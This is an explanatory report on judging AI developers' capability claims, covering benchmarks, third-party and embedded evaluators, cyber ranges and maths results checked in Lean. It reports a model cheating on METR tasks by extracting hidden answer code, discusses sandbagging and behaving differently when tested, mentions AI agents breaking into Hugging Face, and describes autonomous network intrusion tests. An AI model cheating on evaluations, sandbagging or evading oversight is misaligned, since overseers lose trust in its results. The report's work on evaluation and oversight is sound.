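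Favouritism is the more serious worry, because a developer knows how to get the best from its own model and has little reason to work as hard on a rival's. But Opus 5.5 is also Anthropic's, and it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic's skill with its own models explained the 20-point lead, Opus 5.5 should have had much of the benefit. Anthropic could still have tuned the harness specifically to its newest model. The Center for AI Safety also gave Fable 5 a score of 15.8% in July, close to the 17.9% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, which suggests that test conditions hadn't become much more generous in between.

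Anthropic states that every model ran at its highest effort setting unless otherwise noted in the table. Fable 5.2's score on this index comes from "high" effort, although its score on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 comes from "xhigh". The correction to Fable 5's card showed that the top setting isn't always the best. If Anthropic tried several settings on its own model and kept the best score, that score has a small upward bias, of the same kind as with Arena's variants.

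The rest of the table needs the same careful reading. It covers 14 benchmarks, but Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of them and OpenAI has none on three. On FrontierCode 2.0, Gemini scored 41.1% at medium effort, while Fable scored 49.1% at xhigh. The table has no column for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results on office work Epoch AI published the same month. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have compared new models with outdated scores from competitors, which makes the new models look better by comparison.

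Anthropic also included one benchmark that Fable lost, a test of business workflows on which Gemini scored 53.9% and Fable 51.4%. On the same page, it recommends that most people start with Opus 5.5 for everyday work. These are small admissions, since Anthropic sells both Fable and Opus, but they make the page more credible than if it had shown Fable winning every test. Readers still can't tell from the page how many other benchmarks Anthropic ran and left out.

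### Guessing ability from computing power

Outsiders who lack test results sometimes infer a model's capabilities from what went into it, usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high.

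Outsiders could misjudge a closed model if they don't account for improvements in training methods. Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. If that held for two years, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁷ two years earlier. An outsider who assumed the old methods would overestimate the new model's compute 36-fold if they inferred it from ability, and would badly underestimate its ability if they inferred it from compute.

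Even detailed figures from inside a company aren't enough to establish what a model can do. One such figure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses are almost identical, at 0.902 to 0.904. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively, a difference that came from later training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

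In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement about "most" Claude models is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more compute. Outsiders can't verify the figure, and it makes Anthropic look efficient. However, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, acknowledged that publishing it had a competitive downside. McCandlish also supports lowering the compute threshold for regulation to 10²⁵ operations, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

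### A checklist for system cards

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, tells developers what to disclose about a danger test. The team consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test relates to, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out;
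- how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers;
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards and what elicitation;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison makes sense;
- what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed.

A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test that is fully documented would score well.

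Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three cards from spring 2025. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three cards. No card gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned its conclusion.

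Gaps in what a developer reports can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in an easy format, with one correct answer to pick, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. The test's makers later ran both models in the harder format they recommend, where a model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's card did not show. On six tests, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough because the experts had taken the harder format.

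All three graders had helped write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They picked three of the most detailed cards available, so the average card at the time was probably worse. All three cards came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. At least one of the earlier gaps remained in November 2026, when Mowshowitz asked what result would have triggered Anthropic's biology threshold.

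STREAM applies to the tests a developer reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about tests the developer may have left out: whether it ran them on earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the published scores come from a version other than the one released, and what it does to prevent selective reporting. One suggestion is that the developer privately register a test plan in advance and publish a digital fingerprint of it, so that it can't quietly change the plan later. Readers who eventually saw the plan would know which results to expect. In Dye's model, when readers' confidence that a result exists rises from 75% to 99%, the lowest score a developer would publish falls from 33 to 9.

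## Evaluations by third parties

With a system card, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. In a third-party evaluation, an outside organization, such as a non-profit, security firm or government institute, does at least some of that work. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and that permission usually comes with conditions on what they can see and publish. Those conditions affect how much weight a reader should give the results.

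### From agreement to publication

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access through a programming interface to the final checkpoint and a second version, which METR calls "railfree". METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

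METR (2026) ran the model on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of job, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any public model in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how many cheating attempts METR caught and how it scored them, so METR could not settle on a clear figure even with all this access.

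OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before it was published. METR discloses this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have objected to its contents.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviews outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The company offers every tester compensation, such as direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

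According to the contract excerpts on the same page, the terms of the agreement and the tester's own work are confidential, as are the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If OpenAI shelves a model after outsiders have tested it, the testers need OpenAI's written permission to publish their findings, and nobody else can test the model.

A developer with this power could approve good results and hold back bad ones, which is the selective disclosure in Dye's model. But OpenAI approved METR's unflattering account of Sol's cheating, which is some evidence that it doesn't use the power that way.

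METR has also tried separating evaluations from product launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, so a company that takes part can't avoid scrutiny of a strong model by not releasing it.

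### What each degree of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides model access into degrees.

| Access to the model | What the evaluator can do | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | What customers can get, though safeguards and usage limits may hide the model's full ability |
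| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with safeguards off or the reasoning visible | That the model can do a task, or that a refusal was hiding an ability |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each word and some internal values, and train the model on chosen data | How often rare behaviour occurs, and a firmer upper limit on ability |
| White-box | See and change all the internal values, and control how further training works | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that no prompt brought out |

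Black-box access is often enough to show that a model can do something, because one genuine success proves it. Deeper access is more useful for showing that a model can't do something. Failure after an evaluator has trained the model on similar tasks is much better evidence of inability than failure after the evaluator has only reworded the prompt.

Access to word probabilities helps most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-line answer once in 10,000 tries. With black-box access, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can multiply those of each word in the answer and calculate how often it occurs in one pass. This works only for that exact wording, and a model could give the same advice in many other words.

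Information from the developer helps an evaluator interpret a model's behavior. If a model won't answer a chemistry question, for example, the system prompt may show that the developer told it not to. A company might only confirm that its internal results don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, or it might share full internal reports and transcripts, which the evaluator can check for mistakes.

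Evaluators often get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to rely on tests they already have, because they don't have time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the checkpoint tested may end up quite different from the one released.

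Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, and might suit a significant jump in ability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit an evaluation that will determine whether the model is released. The code of practice asks only for "appropriate" access, and the levels are their interpretation of that term.

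### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for models to find. Zero Energy has no planted path and has stronger security controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

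| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. The five hours in Constantin's headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long. Dividing median cost by median time gives $10 to $11 an hour for both models, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper because it finished sooner.

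AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI rates both models at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, and AISI says its findings support that rating. Outside confirmation is especially useful for such a claim, because a developer might announce a dangerous model out of candour or to advertise its power.

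Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error casts more doubt on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate than on the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same head start and still failed every time.

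Even without the error, 12 successes in 12 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% on the Zero Energy network. More runs there would narrow that range but would not measure the failure rate on other networks.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successors is much clearer than some earlier differences between models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later Mythos checkpoint succeeded six times in ten, while the earlier one succeeded three times in ten. The success rates of two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint also completed an industrial control range that no model had passed before, which is better evidence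 that it had improved. Success rates were still rising at AISI's budget limit, so a failure may only have meant that the model ran out of budget.

A real company with weaker controls than those in the Zero Energy test, and nobody watching its systems, would probably be no harder to break into for the same model with its safeguards off. Thesis9 rightly says that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company, because the public version has safeguards. The test is also a poor guide to what would happen at a company with an active security team.

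*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, provides limited evidence about that last case. It reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Evasion matters most when defenders are present, and Zero Energy had no defenders.

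Irregular, a security firm, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI describes its Zero Energy range as more secure than its earlier ranges, and the model beat it on every attempt. Both results can be right, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but each alone gives a rather different picture of the model.

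### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. People use tests to predict what a model will do in ordinary use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The model may follow its rules more carefully, as a driver does with an examiner in the car, or it may hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

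In behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic rated the model's awareness of being tested above the company's threshold in 43% of transcripts. Suppose the tests had found misconduct in 1% of all transcripts, and every case was in the other 57%. The misconduct rate in that group would be about 1.75%, which would be a better estimate for ordinary use than 1%, provided the two groups of tests were otherwise alike.

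They probably aren't alike. A scenario that offers an obvious chance to misbehave is easier to recognise as a test, so the model may recognise the very tests that matter most. Awareness of being tested could also distort results in the other direction, if a model takes a scenario for a game and breaks rules it would respect in real work. An adjustment like the one above therefore gives a rough idea of the possible error but can't correct for it.

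A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence that it can do something much less than it weakens other results. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had known throughout that Zero Energy was a simulation, it would still have had to get through the network's defences. Failures and good behaviour need more caution. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had less than a week with that model.

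Evaluators with white-box access could check the model's internal activations for awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, even when the model doesn't mention it. They could also examine records of the model's real work inside the company, where there was no test to recognise, but only if the company gives them access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by querying a model. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises or in its systems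 under agreed terms.

Anthropic committed itself to this in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. METR started work at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The main arrangements look like this:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, starting with how far AI speeds up its research | Employee-like access for a team of six |
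| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
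| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |

OpenAI lets staff at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read selected tests and many transcripts. Altman's phrase doesn't describe this access, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve which Transluce staff take part.

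NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

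*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing anything it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against rumours, but if an employee warns about something that left no record, Apollo may need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

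Both companies can remove confidential information from reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company request delays in publication.

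Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's first report from inside the company, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a narrower power, to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including the estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

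Transluce accepted a stricter limit in one respect: it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. Until OpenAI releases such a model, the public will have only the company's own claims about it.

The best feature of these agreements is that evaluators can disclose the limits on their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents it as an essential part of the agreement. METR lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If its report mentions no serious refusal, there probably wasn't one, because Transluce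 was free to report one. Readers couldn't infer this under the older OpenAI contract, which required its own terms to be kept secret.

### Whom evaluators depend on

OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and provides its devices and workspace, but Transluce and its staff take no other payment. That removes the most obvious financial pressure, though the need for continued access still puts pressure on Transluce. It intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, the details of which aren't settled, and OpenAI could lose interest if the first report is too embarrassing.

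Goodfire, whose tools analyse the inside of AI models, has closer business ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that its assignment looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might still receive another offer.

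The strongest criticism of METR concerns personal relationships rather than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

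Gyges is right about authority, since METR can report that Anthropic has crossed a threshold but can't make it do anything. The objection about social ties is harder to weigh because few people know how to test the strongest models, and many of them know one another. Stricter rules would exclude some of the most competent evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. Cooling-off periods address part of the problem, but they don't affect friendships.

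Evaluators can also have a stake in finding danger. An organisation that exists to study AI risk can raise money and recruit more easily when the risk looks serious. Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it argued that such evaluators were necessary. Readers should notice this interest, though it doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone who sincerely believed the argument would have done the same.

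Knowing which way an evaluator leans changes how much weight each of its findings deserves. The table gives invented figures for three evaluators examining a model that may be seriously dangerous.

| Evaluator | Raises the alarm if the danger is real | Raises the alarm if it isn't | An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by | An all-clear divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
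| Afraid of losing access | 50% | 2% | 25 | 2 |
| Has a stake in finding danger | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 14 |

If an evaluator fears losing access, its warnings are strong evidence of danger, but its reassurances are weak evidence of safety. The reverse holds for an evaluator that gains from finding danger. METR may feel both pressures at Anthropic, and they won't necessarily cancel out. Using several evaluators with different interests helps more. AISI and OpenAI agree about GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber rating, for example, and their agreement is stronger evidence because AISI is a government institute with no model to sell.

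### Confidentiality and evidence

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter asks for:

- evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on findings;
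- several evaluation organisations, free to report how their conclusions differ;
- public release of findings and evidence, with a time-limited redaction process on specified grounds;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-to-one conversations.

The autumn agreements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI has four evaluators, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. But Transluce's limited access and Apollo's duty to involve OpenAI in some conversations both fall short of the last condition. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models conflicts with the third. Anthropic's heavy redactions may not break the third condition, since the letter accepts protecting intellectual property as a reason to redact. A company could follow the Forum's rules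 and still remove most of the evidence.

The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that word probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as expiring accounts, supervised reading rooms and file-access logs.

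The reasons for protecting trade secrets apply more to how a company built a model than to what the model can do. A rival that hears an unreleased model passed a certain test learns that such a model is possible, which is useful, but learns little about how to make one. A complete ban on publishing results about internal-only models is therefore hard to justify by trade secrets alone. A developer could protect its methods by withholding training details while still letting evaluators publish scores.

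More access would not solve everything. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and METR's experience supports it. METR had Sol's raw reasoning and still couldn't settle on a time horizon. Inside Anthropic, it saw far more than the public will, yet much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

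Zero Energy gave clearer evidence with much less. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra quickly, between 10 and 13 November, because it had already spent five months building the cyber range. It could also run the same test on an older model for comparison, and it plans to test other companies' models. But no cyber range can measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. For that, the public can rely only on METR's partly hidden evidence or on Anthropic's word.

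## Results that can be checked without the model

When a model's output is hard to find but easy to check, outsiders can confirm it without access to the model or trust in its developer. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, regardless of who or what found them. In 2026, most of the best examples came from mathematics.

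### A counterexample that anyone can run

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around each point, is 1 everywhere. A second polynomial map, sending (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes the first. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new.

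Alpöge's counterexample is a map in three variables. A reader can check it by confirming that its Jacobian determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. Such a map has no inverse, because one output would have to lead back to two inputs. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short piece of code that verifies the counterexample. On the day of the announcement, people also published checks in two proof-checking programs. One of these checks was *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026). Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

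The conjecture is therefore false, and readers don't have to trust Anthropic to accept that. The evidence about Claude is less complete. Ramos and colleagues record that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Readers can't tell from the map how many attempts came before it or how much Alpöge guided them.

### What a proof checker confirms

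A proof can run to hundreds of pages, and referees can take months to check it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do most of the checking. Its main attraction, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. An author writes both a theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel tests every step of the proof. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. A careless or dishonest author can't get a false step through unless the kernel has a bug.

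A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the headline claim. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

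People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the faulty version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code accidentally assumed that some number was both odd and even, any conclusion would follow, and Lean would accept the proof.

Reading the formal statement of a theorem can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

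Running the check can also require powerful hardware. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory checking it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also contain bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is sound, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being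 asked to. When a result is reported as checked by Lean, a mismatch between the headline and the statement Lean checked is a more likely problem than a faulty kernel.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 of them. That is a success rate of roughly 9.3%, counting partial progress as success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Counting only the claimed full solutions, about 234, the rate would be 5.9%.

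The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had broken the argument in one, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up, so three in 722, found after one day's reading, is only a lower bound on the error rate.

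Even when a result comes with Lean code, the code may not cover the paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean files beside the paper could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

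The number of failures matters a great deal for what people can conclude about the model, though not for whether a particular proof is correct. Someone with a similar problem should expect roughly a one in eleven chance of making progress, which they couldn't learn from a list of 372 successes. Leech and colleagues put the computing for each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, but if the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

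How useful a 9% success rate is depends on how easily people can recognise the failures. A mathematician with eleven proofs, one of them correct, can use Lean to reject the other ten, but a manager with eleven business plans, one of them good, may be unable to tell which to choose.

OpenAI had been less open in August, when it announced solutions to ten old problems at a cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. On Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that it had tried about 500. That would make the success rate 2% and the cost of each solution as much as $100,000. Because OpenAI had not published the number, nobody outside the company could rule the rumour out.

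The choice of problems also affects the rate. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, and a different mix of problems could account for much of the gap. A developer could also raise its rate by adding easy questions that nobody had bothered to answer. Using a list that someone else fixed in advance avoids this. *About FrontierMath* describes Epoch AI's collection of open problems as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

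An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The prompts are public for only ten results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". That was an overstatement, since OpenAI had published the approximate number of problems attempted. Marcus's objection that outsiders don't know how OpenAI had trained the model was better founded.

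### What the Navier–Stokes proof leaves open

The same unreleased model produced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a smooth flow can break down under them. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the Lean version of the proof.

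Even when a result can be checked without the model, its exact statement matters. OpenAI's theorem resolves the official problem using an outside force, which the problem allows, but a casual reader might think it shows a fluid breaking down without one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge proved the unforced case separately on 20 November, with a great deal of help from AI.

For almost everything else about the result, the public depends on OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents worked at once, and they had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing it in Lean took another 17 hours. The agents had plenty of human direction:

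- Staff assigned different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents.
- After about 100 agents had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
- They used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

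The theorem is evidence of what the model can do with a skilled team and a huge budget. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Outsiders can roughly check that estimate. OpenAI reports about 300 billion output tokens (pieces of text) for all the problems it attempted. Willison prices these at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at the same rate. OpenAI's own costs for the unreleased model may have been quite different.

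OpenAI had tried the model on all the open Millennium problems, and the September announcement contained a solution to one. That is better than anyone expected of a machine a year earlier, but an assessment of the model should also count the other attempts.

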